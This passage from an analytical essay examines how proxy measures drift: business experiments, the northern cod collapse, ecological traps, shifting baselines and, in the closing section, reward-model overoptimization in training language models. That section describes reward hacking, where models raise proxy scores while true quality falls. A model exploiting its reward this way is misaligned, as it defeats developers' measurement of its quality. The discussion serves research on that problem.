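When audience share had fallen, good news about listening time reduced the planned changes by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. When audience share had risen, bad news about listening time increased them by 10 points, but this effect was not statistically significant. Audia and Brion conclude that people gave weight to the secondary measure only when it made their performance look better.

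The figures don't support the word "only". The two effects differ by 8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −10 to 26, calculated from the study's means and standard deviations. The students may therefore have given listening time the same weight in both situations. Their answers to a later question, about which measure had mattered more to their own assessment, are better evidence for self-protection. Of those with falling audience share and rising listening time, 71 per cent gave listening time more importance than the instructions did, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

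The third row of the table matters most for a drifting proxy. In that row, the measure everyone watches looks good, but one they consider less important looks bad. Students in that position planned to change 31 per cent of the schedule, compared with 56 per cent for students who had bad news on both measures. Their response may have been reasonable, since they had no reason to think that audience share was misleading. But managers whose main measure had drifted would see the same combination of readings.

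The second study covered eight American manufacturers of hard disk drives between the early 1980s and 1999. It had 88 observations, one per firm per year. Audia and Brion treated revenue growth as the main measure and profitability as the secondary one, because the industry celebrated growth and share prices correlated more strongly with growth (0.28) than with profitability (0.07). They treated new products as a sign of willingness to change.

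Among firms whose revenue growth had worsened since the previous year, those with improved profitability introduced fewer new products the following year than those whose profitability had also worsened. Audia and Brion put the gap at 35 per cent, although their coefficient implies about 30 per cent as a ratio of the two rates. Among firms whose revenue growth had improved, profitability made no significant difference. A wider sample of 26 manufacturers showed a similar pattern. As with the students, the estimates were too imprecise to show that the effect of profitability really differed between the two conditions. Firms with healthy profits may also have had good reasons to launch fewer products, so the study cannot show that their managers were deceiving themselves.

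### Why good readings discourage checks

Checking a proxy against an anchor costs money, and good readings make the expense look unnecessary. Van Thiel and Leeuw write that people often discover a performance paradox only when it is too late, because nobody sees a need to intervene while everything is going well, or appears to be.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a proxy has drifted, and that undetected drift would cost the company £300,000. A check that would prevent this loss is worth £30,000 on average, so it is worth buying at £20,000. After a year of excellent scores on the proxy, the manager feels reassured, lowers the estimate to 5 per cent and cancels the check, which now seems worth only £15,000.

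The reassurance is justified only if an excellent year is less likely with a drifted proxy than with a valid one. If it is equally likely with both, the probability of drift should stay at 10 per cent. If staff have found an easier way to raise the proxy, excellent years become more likely under drift. Say they occur 90 per cent of the time with a drifted proxy and 60 per cent with a valid one. The probability of drift then rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 per cent, and the check that the manager cancelled is worth about £43,000, more than it was before the excellent year.

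Good readings justify some reassurance when drift would make performance look worse than it is, as it did with the Dutch police. Other things being equal, organisations should also detect this kind of drift sooner, because a police force that looks worse than it is has more reason to question the indicator than a hospital whose waiting list looks shorter than it is. None of these studies tests this directly.

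The person who decides on the check may also have something to lose. A manager whose bonus depends on the proxy gains nothing if the check confirms it, and could lose the bonus if the check shows that it no longer works. An outsider would have to insist on the check, but public agencies often face little such pressure. Van Thiel and Leeuw note that these agencies usually can't go bankrupt, that many are monopolies with no competitor to compare them with, and that governments depend on the agencies' own expertise to interpret the figures.

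Van Thiel and Leeuw illustrate late discovery with the fireworks factory explosion in Enschede, in the Netherlands, which killed more than 20 people in May 2000. Poor supervision had let illegal activities there go undiscovered, and the authorities had renewed the factory's licence. Officials evidently took the absence of bad news for good news. But the failure was a lack of inspections, so the case is weak evidence of how long people trust an indicator that has drifted.

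### How often do organisations notice in time?

There seems to be no good estimate of how often organisations go on trusting a measure that no longer works. Known cases come mostly from organisations that eventually found the problem, often after it had done harm. Suppose 100 measures go out of date. Organisations quietly correct 40 early, discover 20 after damage, and never notice the other 40. If only the 20 damaging discoveries lead to publications, a reader will conclude that organisations almost always notice too late. The reader would see the same 20 publications if organisations had corrected 75 early and missed only 5.

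A reliable estimate of how often organisations trust measures that no longer work would require a random sample of measures in current use, including those nobody suspects, and an independent way to check each one. Organisations that re-check their measures on a fixed schedule could provide some of this evidence if they also recorded the checks that found no problem.

The experiments can't fill the gap because their participants were students or online workers who made decisions about imaginary organisations in a single session. None had built a career on a measure or watched one fail slowly. Real managers might defend a familiar measure more stubbornly than these participants, but they might also know its faults better because they see the customers or patients the figures describe.

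### Reasons to keep an old measure

An organisation can know that a measure has faults and still sensibly keep it. One reason is that a new measure's results may not be comparable with earlier ones. Suppose a city's index of street cleanliness reads 70, 72 and 74 in successive years, and a new index reads 68 in the fourth. The streets may have become dirtier, or the new index may be stricter. If the old index is always 4 points too high, the differences between its yearly readings are still correct, and the city would lose that information by switching.

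Van Thiel and Leeuw warn that a performance paradox becomes more likely when indicators never change, but they also recommend comparing reports over several years. They endorse Meyer and Gupta's remedy, which is to use several uncorrelated indicators that vary yet remain comparable. This is hard to achieve, since each change to the set breaks part of the comparison.

Contracts can also keep an outdated measure in use. The reforms that van Thiel and Leeuw describe separated governments from the agencies that carry out their policies, and the contracts between them use indicators to measure an agency's performance. Changing an indicator may therefore mean reopening the contract, and an agency that would earn less under the new terms has reason to refuse. A new measure also requires new data, training and usually a period of running both measures together. If a proxy has drifted only slightly,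 these costs could exceed the harm it does. However, neither van Thiel and Leeuw nor the surrogation experiments measure these costs, so this explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated.

The replacement may also be worse. Van Thiel and Leeuw point out that an organisation that develops its own indicators has more opportunity to make itself look good. It can do this without falsifying anything. Suppose it considers ten measures, each equal to its true performance plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it adopts the measure with the highest reading, that reading will be about 7.7 points too high on average. An old measure that had drifted by 4 points would be more accurate. Letting the government write the indicators avoids this problem but creates another, because agencies rarely volunteer information that nobody requested.

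Claims that a measure has stopped working also deserve some suspicion, because poor performers have reason to make them. Audia and Brion describe research by Elsbach and Kramer, which found that members of leading business schools often dismissed a disappointing *Business Week* ranking as irrelevant and pointed to qualities on which their school did well. Wiebrens and Essers, who wanted to replace the Dutch police indicator, had separate evidence that arrests and convictions were rising. That evidence is not decisive, because arrests can rise when there is more crime. If crime grew faster than arrests, the police may really have been solving a smaller share of it.

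Finally, a measure that no longer ranks people well may still detect a large fall in performance. In the example of the hospital wards that caught up with one another, M differs from V by an error with a standard deviation of 1. A ward whose V fell by 4 would stand out, even though small differences between wards are now mostly noise. A hospital that dropped the measure because every ward now scored well would give up this protection, and the wards might also lose a reason to keep up the work that raised their scores.

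## How did outdated signals mislead fisheries managers and animals?

A measure that has become less informative may still register a large decline, but not reliably. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, trawlers' catch rates off Newfoundland and Labrador stayed high while the northern cod stock collapsed. Canada closed the 500-year-old fishery on 2 July 1992. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, reports that the stock had declined by up to 95 per cent since the early 1960s and that 30,000 to 40,000 jobs were lost. The government predicted that the stock would recover within two years, but the moratorium lasted until 2024.

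### Catch per unit effort

Nobody can count the cod in the sea, so fisheries scientists often rely on catch per unit effort, the weight or number of fish caught per hour of fishing or other unit of work. This costs little because the boats are fishing anyway, but it reflects everything that affects fishing as well as the number of fish. Scientists therefore try to adjust for differences between vessels, gear, areas and seasons. A common model of what remains is:

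CPUE = a × biomass^b

The catch rate can be modelled as *a* × biomass^*b*, where biomass is the total weight of the fish, *a* is how easily boats catch them, and *b* determines how the catch rate changes with biomass. If *b* is 1, the catch rate is proportional to biomass, so an 80 per cent fall in biomass cuts the catch rate to 20 per cent of its old value. If *b* is 0.7, the same fall cuts it to 0.2^0.7, or 32 per cent. A catch rate that falls more slowly than the stock is called hyperstable.

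A manager who assumed that b was 1 would conclude that 32 per cent of the stock was left, about 1.6 times the true amount. If the manager then set a quota meant to take a fifth of the fish, the boats would take almost a third of them.

Hyperstability seems to be common. *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* (Harley, Myers and Dunn, 2001) compared 297 series of catch rates with independent estimates from research trawl surveys. The mean value of b was between 0.64 and 0.75 for cod, flatfish and the wider order to which cod belong. Simulations suggested that these estimates were about 10 per cent too high, which would put the true means nearer 0.58 to 0.68. Cod showed the least hyperstability, though even for cod 76 per cent of the estimated distribution of b lay below 1. The catch rates were also noisy. Even for flatfish, which had the most precise rates, the typical error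 was about 42 per cent, so a single year's catch rate could easily hide a substantial fall in abundance.

*Species differences, but not habitat, influence catch rate hyperstability* (Mosley, Dassow and colleagues, 2022) describes several reasons why catch rates in recreational fishing may stay high as fish become scarcer. Anglers may target places where fish gather, or better equipment may make up for the scarcity. Less skilled anglers may also give up as fishing gets harder. Suppose ten skilled anglers each catch four fish a day and ten novices each catch one, for an average of 2.5. If the stock halves and everyone's catch halves with it, the average drops to 1.25. But if the novices then stop fishing, the average among the remaining anglers is 2, only 20 per cent below the original average.

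A catch rate can be hyperstable without having drifted. If a and b stay constant, anyone who knows b can work back from a catch rate of 32 per cent to a stock of 20 per cent. Managers go wrong in that case by assuming the relation is a straight line, as the farmer did when judging rainfall from the harvest. Drift occurs when a changes, for instance because skippers buy better sonar. If b is 1 and a doubles while the biomass halves, the catch rate stays the same, and knowing b doesn't help to detect the decline. Much of the argument about northern cod is over whether managers misread a constant relation or the relation itself changed.

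### How cod became easier to catch

Research vessels tow their nets at randomly chosen places, so they sample areas with few fish as well as areas with many. Hutchings (1996) used these tows in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* to show how the stock thinned out. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows catching less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76 to 97 per cent, while the share catching 100 to 500 kg fell from 22 to 2 per cent. Tows catching more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992 and then disappeared.

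Commercial skippers look for dense patches of fish rather than fishing at random. Suppose tows in the three classes bring up 20, 250 and 1,000 kg. The average research tow would then have fallen from about 85 kg to 39 kg, while a skipper who could always find a dense patch would have caught 1,000 kg per tow throughout. Hutchings proposes that cod from the surrounding areas kept refilling a small, constant number of dense groups. Boats could therefore take a growing share of the stock as it shrank.

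Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, found that catch rates tended to be higher when there were fewer cod. They analysed 275,488 trawl sets (a set is one lowering and hauling of the net) recorded by observers aboard commercial vessels. Across the whole stock, the correlation between catch rate and biomass was −0.45. Hyperstability with a constant *a* can't produce this negative correlation, because for any *b* above 0 the catch rate still falls when the stock does.

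The negative correlation is less certain than it may appear from the number of sets. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) describes a data set of the same size, covering 1981 to 1992. If the correlation was calculated from one value for each of those 12 years, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.17. The true correlation could then have been weakly positive, but not as strongly positive as managers needed.

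The crowding was especially severe in the Bonavista corridor, a route that migrating cod follow across the continental shelf. Rose and Kulka estimate that the corridor held more than 450,000 tonnes of cod in 1990 and less than 25,000 tonnes in 1993. As the remaining fish crowded together, catch rates there rose until the fishery closed.

Those figures describe only the corridor, not the whole stock. Rose and colleagues report that cod had built up in the south to about four times their density in the 1980s, while numbers further north declined. Good catches in the corridor in 1990 therefore reflected real local abundance but were a poor guide to the whole stock. As the corridor emptied, good catches became misleading about cod numbers there too. The research survey's readings for the south also rose while the stock declined, so even an anchor measure would have misled anyone who looked only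 at its southern readings.

The relationship between catch rate and population can also reverse on land. *Relationships of catch-per-unit-effort metrics with abundance vary depending on sampling method* (Allen, Roberts and Bauder, 2020) compared the number of bobcats Wisconsin hunters killed per day with population estimates. From 1993 to 2002, while the population was growing, the correlation was 0.54, though not statistically significant. From 2003 to 2013, when the population mostly shrank, the correlation was −0.86, and the kill rate doubled from 0.16 to 0.33 bobcats a day.

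Allen and colleagues suggest that hunters had become choosier about which animals they killed. But counting the bobcats that hunters caught and released hardly changed the result, so choosiness can't be the whole explanation. Wisconsin had also been issuing fewer permits. The population estimates come from a model that uses harvest data, so smaller harvests might have made the population appear to shrink more than it did.

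### What managers knew, and how they weighed it

Government scientists estimated the cod stock mainly by reconstructing it from past catches. If you add up all the fish from one birth year that boats ever caught, and allow for natural deaths, you can work out how many must have been alive at each age. This works well for fish born long ago, nearly all of which are dead, but it reveals little about fish that are still alive. So for recent years, which matter most when setting a quota, scientists have to adjust the reconstruction to fit an index such as the commercial catch rate or the research survey.

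*Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) describes how scientists changed their index of cod abundance. In 1983 they used catch rates alone. In 1984 they averaged results from catch rates and the survey, and their estimate of the stock fell. It fell further in 1985, when they discarded catch rates from before 1977. That was the year Canada extended its control of fishing to 200 nautical miles and its own trawlers began to replace foreign fleets. Canadian and foreign catch rates were related to biomass in different ways, so combining them had confused a change of boats with a change in the stock.

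By then the department could compare the commercial index with the survey, and the two disagreed. According to Hutchings and Myers (1994), estimates based on commercial data implied that the stock had tripled between 1978 and 1988, while those based on surveys implied little change. Winters had already warned in a 1986 working paper that the assessments had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s. When he reweighted the catch rates using survey results, they showed a decline from 1983 to 1985 instead of a rise.

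Winters was probably wrong about those years. In later reconstructions, which used more complete catch data, the population grew by about 60 per cent between 1980 and 1985. The survey wasn't fully reliable either. Its results jumped in 1986 while catch rates barely changed, which inflated the following year's stock estimate. Surveys also showed many young cod born in 1986 and 1987, but most of these had disappeared by the age of 5 or 6. Murphy and Shelton largely attribute the overestimates in the 1991 and 1992 assessments to this.

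Scientists gave the survey about seven times the weight of the catch rates in 1988, averaged results from the two again in 1989, and dropped catch rates from the calculation in May 1992, two months before the closure. Averaging was a reasonable compromise when either index could be wrong, but if one implied a stock of 300,000 tonnes and the other correctly implied 100,000, the average would still be twice the actual stock.

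Inshore fishers' catches provided another warning. These fishers set traps and gillnets near the coast and could not follow the cod to dense groups offshore. Their catches in some areas fell between 1982 and 1987, and the government appointed a task group to find out why. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000) report in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* that fishers' catch rates fell by 40 per cent for traps and 75 per cent for gillnets from 1980 to 1991. The underlying decline may have been steeper, because fishers had also switched to larger traps and smaller meshes and left their gillnets in the water for longer.

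Murphy and Shelton dispute the common claim that inshore fishers correctly identified a decline in the early 1980s. They attribute the poor catches to weak generations born in 1976 and 1977, and point out that gillnet catches in several areas recovered when stronger generations grew up. They also criticise Hutchings and Myers's earlier analysis of inshore catch rates because its data covered only boats longer than 35 feet, which landed a relatively small share of the inshore cod.

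For traps, the trend depended on how the analyst averaged the records. Suppose one boat catches 10 tonnes in one day and another catches 10 tonnes in ten days. The next year, in the same number of days, the first catches 8 tonnes and the second catches 20. The average of the two boats' daily rates falls from 5.5 to 5 tonnes per day, but total catch divided by total days rises from 1.8 to 2.5 tonnes per day.

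Gillnet catch rates declined under both methods in the three southern bays that Murphy and Shelton examined. Because gillnets catch older cod, the decline was a real sign of trouble. But trap catches, which consist of younger fish, boomed in much of the region until shortly before the closure. People may prefer whichever indicator looks better, as some students running an imaginary radio station did, but even an impartial reader would have found the inshore evidence mixed.

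### Did the fish move, and did the catch rates cause the collapse?

Rose and colleagues argue that cod moved south in the early 1990s because of colder water, changes in their main prey (a small fish called capelin), and the long-term effects of fishing. Hutchings argued in 1996 that the cod did not move, and that fishing removed them first in the north and then further south, which can look like a migration on a map.

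Rose and colleagues report three things that would be expected if the cod had moved: a build-up in the south, changes in places where nobody was fishing, and cod with northern traits in southern catches. Cod caught in the south in the early 1990s had as many vertebrae as northern cod and could produce as much natural antifreeze. They had also grown slowly, like northern cod, but poor feeding in the south could also explain that. This is good evidence that some cod moved, but it doesn't show that fishing was unimportant. Rose and colleagues say that decades of overfishing caused the decline. By 2022 Hutchings accepted that shifts in distribution might have amplified the effects of cold water, but still blamed overfishing for most of the collapse.

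This disagreement affects how we interpret the catch rates. If cold water and scarce prey drove cod towards the trawlers, an outside condition changed the relation between catch rate and biomass. If cod from thinner areas refilled the dense groups as the stock shrank, catchability depended on stock size. In that case, scientists could in principle have estimated how catch rate varied with biomass and corrected for it.

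Murphy and Shelton find little sign of such a curve. They fitted a straight line and a power curve to catch rates for each age group, and the two fits differed only slightly. Catch rates stayed close to the line until about 1988 and tended to lie above it in 1989 and 1990. In the model, this means that b was close to 1 and a rose near the end. Catch rates were low when the stock was small around 1980, but high as it shrank again around 1990. A single curve would not easily fit both periods, so drift seems a better explanation than stable hyperstability.

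In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) recalculated the stock estimates from survey data alone and compared them with those that also used catch rates.

Shelton concludes that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

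This is compatible with the results from Harley and colleagues, since cod were the least hyperstable of the groups they studied. It is also compatible with drift in the last years before the closure, because a proxy can mislead people without causing most of the damage. Neither side is neutral, since Shelton worked for the department that made the assessments and Hutchings was one of its best-known critics. But both agree that offshore catch rates stayed high while the stock declined.

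### The stock in 2026

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the weight of spawning cod at 542,000 tonnes (95 per cent confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000). The inputs include research surveys, landings, tagged fish and the supply of capelin, but no series of commercial catch rates. The department gives a 70 per cent probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone".

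Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) reports that the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes in June 2026. *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), by the campaign group Oceana Canada, puts the total at more than 65,000 tonnes when foreign fleets and recreational fishing are included. Fisheries and Oceans Canada projects a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if the catch is about 64,000 tonnes a year.

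Oceana Canada also accuses the department of overstating the recovery by shifting its benchmarks. The Healthy Zone begins at 80 per cent of the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch, and the Critical Zone lies below 40 per cent. Scientists estimate that biomass from how fast cod grow, mature and die, and changes in some of these rates have lowered it. For example, if a stock stays at 200,000 tonnes while this benchmark falls from 250,000 to 160,000 tonnes, the stock's status improves from 80 to 125 per cent of the benchmark.

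The department acknowledges that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the change in biomass would justify. Hutchings wrote in 2022 that the stock had not risen above the lower limit. The 2026 assessment estimates that the 2022 stock was 1.2 times that limit, although the confidence interval includes values below 1. A lower benchmark can be right for setting quotas if the sea now supports fewer cod, but it can't show how much of the earlier stock has been lost.

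The assessment's indicators also conflict. As catches rose, scientists expected fishers to return more tags from marked cod, but they did not. Taken at face value, the tag data imply that boats are removing a smaller share of the stock than the survey and catch data suggest. The department left out tag data from 2020 onwards, which made its estimates more stable. If the same catch is a smaller share of the stock, the stock must be larger, so leaving out the tags was not obviously a way to make the stock look healthier. The cause of the conflict is still unknown. Fishers may be reporting a smaller share of the tags they find, or the survey may be catching a different share of the cod than it used to.

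The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor (2026), welcomed the assessment and said it matched the signs of rebuilding that harvesters had reported for years. Those reports deserve attention, but harvesters would benefit from a larger quota, and trawler crews also had good fishing around 1990.

### Ecological traps

Animals also rely on proxies. A bird or insect choosing where to breed usually can't tell how many of its young would survive there, so it has evolved to respond to cues that predicted breeding success under past conditions. An ecological trap is a habitat that animals prefer to the alternatives, or like equally, even though they do worse there.

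Dwernychuk and Boag (1972) described an early example from islands in Alberta, where ducks nested among gulls that kept other predators away from the eggs. Few ducklings survived after hatching, because the gulls ate them. Dwernychuk and Boag suggested that the habit had developed when the islands held terns, which offered similar protection but did not eat the ducklings. The gulls had replaced the terns, and the ducks kept nesting in what looked like the same safe place. A researcher who counted only hatched eggs would also have wrongly concluded that the ducks were safer among the gulls.

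Mayflies face a similar problem with roads. Their larvae live in water, and the adults live only briefly, so a female has little time to find somewhere to lay her eggs. Mayflies find water by detecting the light it reflects, which is horizontally polarised (its waves vibrate mostly in one plane). Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) showed that dry asphalt polarises light in the same way, especially if it is dark and smooth. Mayflies near a stream in Hungary swarmed over a road, mated there and laid their eggs on it, where the eggs dried out. In experiments, the insects preferred sheets of shiny black plastic to duller or paler surfaces.

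Asphalt can polarise light more strongly than the stream, so it can attract more than its share of mayflies. Suppose roads make up 30 per cent of the suitable-looking surface in a valley, and each square metre of road attracts twice as many egg-laying females as a square metre of water. The roads would then receive 0.6/1.3, or about 46 per cent, of the eggs. Mayflies can't learn from the mistake because the adults die before their eggs would have hatched, whereas a longer-lived bird that loses its brood can try somewhere else the following year.

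Robertson and Hutto (2006) explain in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* that a change in the environment can create a trap by making a habitat more attractive, making it worse, or both. The road is a new place with a strong cue and no value, whereas the gulls made a familiar place worse without changing the cue much.

To show that a habitat is a trap, Robertson and Hutto require evidence that animals like it at least as much as another habitat but survive or reproduce less well there. Low breeding success in a crowded habitat isn't enough. Preference is often the hardest part to establish, because young birds, for example, might settle in a poor wood after older birds have driven them out of a good one. Researchers therefore look at which habitat fills first, where dominant animals settle, or what animals choose in an experiment. When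 Robertson and Hutto reviewed published claims, few met their criteria, and they concluded that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

The mayflies meet the criteria unusually well because the experiments showed a preference and eggs cannot survive on a dry road. But how much the roads harm a whole population depends on how many females reach water instead.

It matters for conservation whether animals use a bad habitat because they prefer it or because the good one is full. Suppose each animal in the good habitat leaves 1.2 offspring that survive to breed, and each animal in the bad one leaves 0.4. If animals use the bad habitat only when the good one is full, a small population will live entirely in the good habitat and grow by 20 per cent per generation. If 60 per cent prefer the bad habitat, the average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.2, or 0.72, and the population shrinks by 28 per cent per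 generation even though the good habitat has room for every animal.

### Density as a sign of habitat quality

Ecologists can also misjudge habitats. Counting animals is much easier than following their survival and breeding, so people often assume that a habitat with more animals is better. Van Horne (1983), in *Density as a misleading indicator of habitat quality*, argued that this assumption can fail for several reasons. Researchers may count animals in summer even though survival depends on where they spend the winter. Numbers may also reflect good conditions a few years ago rather than conditions now.

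Social behaviour can even make population density higher in poor habitat than in good habitat. Suppose ten dominant adults hold a good meadow and raise 30 young, while twenty younger adults crowd into a poor field next door and raise 10. The field has twice as many adults but produces a third as many young. Van Horne proposed that a measure of habitat quality should include survival and expected offspring as well as density.

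In this example, density can be a valid proxy for habitat quality at first and become misleading as the population grows. When there are few animals, they all live in the meadow, so the better habitat has the higher count. Once the meadow is full, each additional animal goes to the field, until the field has the higher count even though neither habitat has changed. The cod did roughly the opposite, becoming concentrated as the stock shrank, but in both cases local density depended on the size of the whole population.

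Density is still often useful. Bock and Jones (2004) reviewed studies of birds in Europe and North America and found that birds were usually more common where they bred more successfully. The exceptions occurred more often in habitats that people had disturbed, as one would expect if birds were using cues from older landscapes. A manager therefore has most reason to check breeding success where the land has recently changed.

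### Shifting baselines

Even an accurate count can mislead people who compare it with the wrong starting point. Pauly (1995), in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. If a stock shrinks by 30 per cent during each career, three generations will each report a moderate loss, although only 34 per cent of the original stock is left at the end. For a similar reason, no one noticed that the survey was losing half a percentage point of accuracy a month, but its older readings were still on file, whereas those for a fishery may never have existed.

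Pauly's remedy was to treat old accounts as data. He gave the example of a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s complained that bluefin tuna, which nobody would buy, were getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. A scientist whose records began decades later might not have known that the tuna had ever been there.

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested the idea by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and some had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day. Comparing best days could exaggerate the decline, because older fishers have had more days to choose from and people may remember an exceptional catch as larger than it was. But these biases can't easily explain why younger fishers didn't know that so many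 species had once been common.

A baseline can also make a recovery look more complete than it is. A scientist who started work in 1995, when northern cod reached their lowest recorded level, has seen the stock grow many times over, but one who started in the early 1960s would remember far more fish. The department's model goes back only to 1954. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, by Schijns, Froese and colleagues, covers a much longer period and reports that people fished the stock sustainably for about 500 years before industrial trawlers depleted it within a few decades.

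## How do proxies go out of date in machine learning?

Just as fishing crews changed what a catch rate meant by following the cod, training can change what a machine learning score means. A model trained on the score, or on data that contain the test, may no longer behave like the models people first used to check the score.

### Deployed predictors

The simplest proxy in machine learning is a trained model that predicts something people cannot observe yet. Its formula stays fixed while the world changes.

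Google Flu Trends, the best-known example, used Americans' searches from 2008 to estimate how many of them were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. The anchor measure was the official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which arrived about two weeks later. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine were partly to blame. For example, suggesting related searches may have led more people to look up flu whether or not they were ill.

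Some of the error was probably there from the start. Google chose the search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched only 1,152 data points, so some terms may have matched by chance or because people searched for them more in winter.

The searches still contained useful information about flu. According to Lazer and colleagues, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points and a forecast from older CDC figures had an average error of 0.31, but combining the two reduced it to 0.23. The delay in CDC figures can't explain two years of overestimates, since Google could have used those figures to correct its model every few weeks.

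The University of Michigan's hospital noticed a similar problem faster because the errors interrupted staff. In April 2020 it switched off a model that warned staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the model was raising too many false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the alarms to changes in the hospital's patients during the pandemic. If the model had started to miss cases instead, someone would have had to compare its scores with later diagnoses to notice. The review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that few organisations make such comparisons.

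### How a reward model goes out of date

Training a chatbot can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than people could judge, so developers use a reward model to score them. Keeping a reward model accurate is harder than keeping a flu forecast accurate, because training the chatbot on the reward model's scores changes the answers the model then has to score.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer. Next, the developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, on the assumption that:

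P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The developers adjust the reward model until the choices people made are as likely as possible under this formula. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

People judged only answers that the language model wrote before this last step. Suppose an answer's quality rises by one point for every 10 words up to 100 words, then falls by one point for every 10 words after that. Suppose also that the original model's answers are between 50 and 90 words long. A reward model that gives one point per 10 words will rank every pair of these answers correctly.

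Training then pushes the language model towards longer answers, until they are between 160 and 200 words long. The average score rises from 7 to 18 while the average quality falls from 7 to 2, and the reward model now gives the worse answer in every pair the higher score.

In this example, only the inputs have changed. People's tastes haven't, so there is no real drift in the machine-learning sense. The proxy fails anyway because the reward model learned a rule that works only for short answers, much as the farmer in a dry region learned that more rain always means more grain.

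Collecting more judgements of the original answers wouldn't help, because the rule already fits them perfectly. Ackermann and colleagues show more generally that even unlimited judgements of old answers may not produce the best reward model for new ones. They assume that the reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgement exactly, which seems a safe assumption.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score when the language model moves too far from the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the models become more different. The penalty keeps the language model's answers within the range that the reward model scores reliably, but it also limits how much the language model can improve.

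### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They fitted smaller reward models to its judgements and later used it as the anchor measure to check them. As they optimised against a smaller reward model, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

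The simplest way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, they found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 would give about the same gold score as choosing the best of 6.

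Ackermann and colleagues directly tracked a reward model's accuracy in a toy problem where each "answer" was a point on a plane. The reward model ranked pairs of points accurately at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as training moved the points elsewhere. The true reward rose and then fell.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two more realistic tasks. In one, a language model played a clinical counsellor, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, the language model wrote short stories. The scores the reward models gave kept rising over 200 training steps, but the counsellor's result on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the story writer's fell from 58.9 to 54.8. These benchmarks are proxies too, so the true decline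 in quality may have been larger or smaller.

The answers had also become repetitive. The share of the counsellor's replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". This suggests a second way for a reward model to go out of date. A harmless opening such as "Okay" becomes irritating when most replies use it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot account for how common the opening has become, so the same score can be right early in training and wrong later.

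A reward can also become less useful without lowering quality. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that score writing and role-play. As the language model improved, its answers received increasingly similar scores, which provided little signal for further training. Organisational measures become less useful in the same way when everyone's performance converges.

Rewards don't always fail as the model changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a reward based on an AI judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. An answer key not used in training served as the anchor. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. This is good evidence that a reward can stay valid through some change in the model. But 100 steps is a short run, and questions with definite answers leave less room for error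 than counselling does.

Some other rewards have done worse in longer runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a separate judge, but some researchers reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, which requires neither a judge nor an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

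Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question ten times. It gives the same wrong answer three times, six different wrong answers once each, and the right answer once. The majority rule wrongly rewards the three matching answers and wrongly rejects the right one, but it correctly rejects the other six, so 60 per cent of its decisions are correct. Training then makes the most common answer more frequent until the model gives it all ten times. The average reward has risen from 0.3 to 1, but every decision is now wrong.

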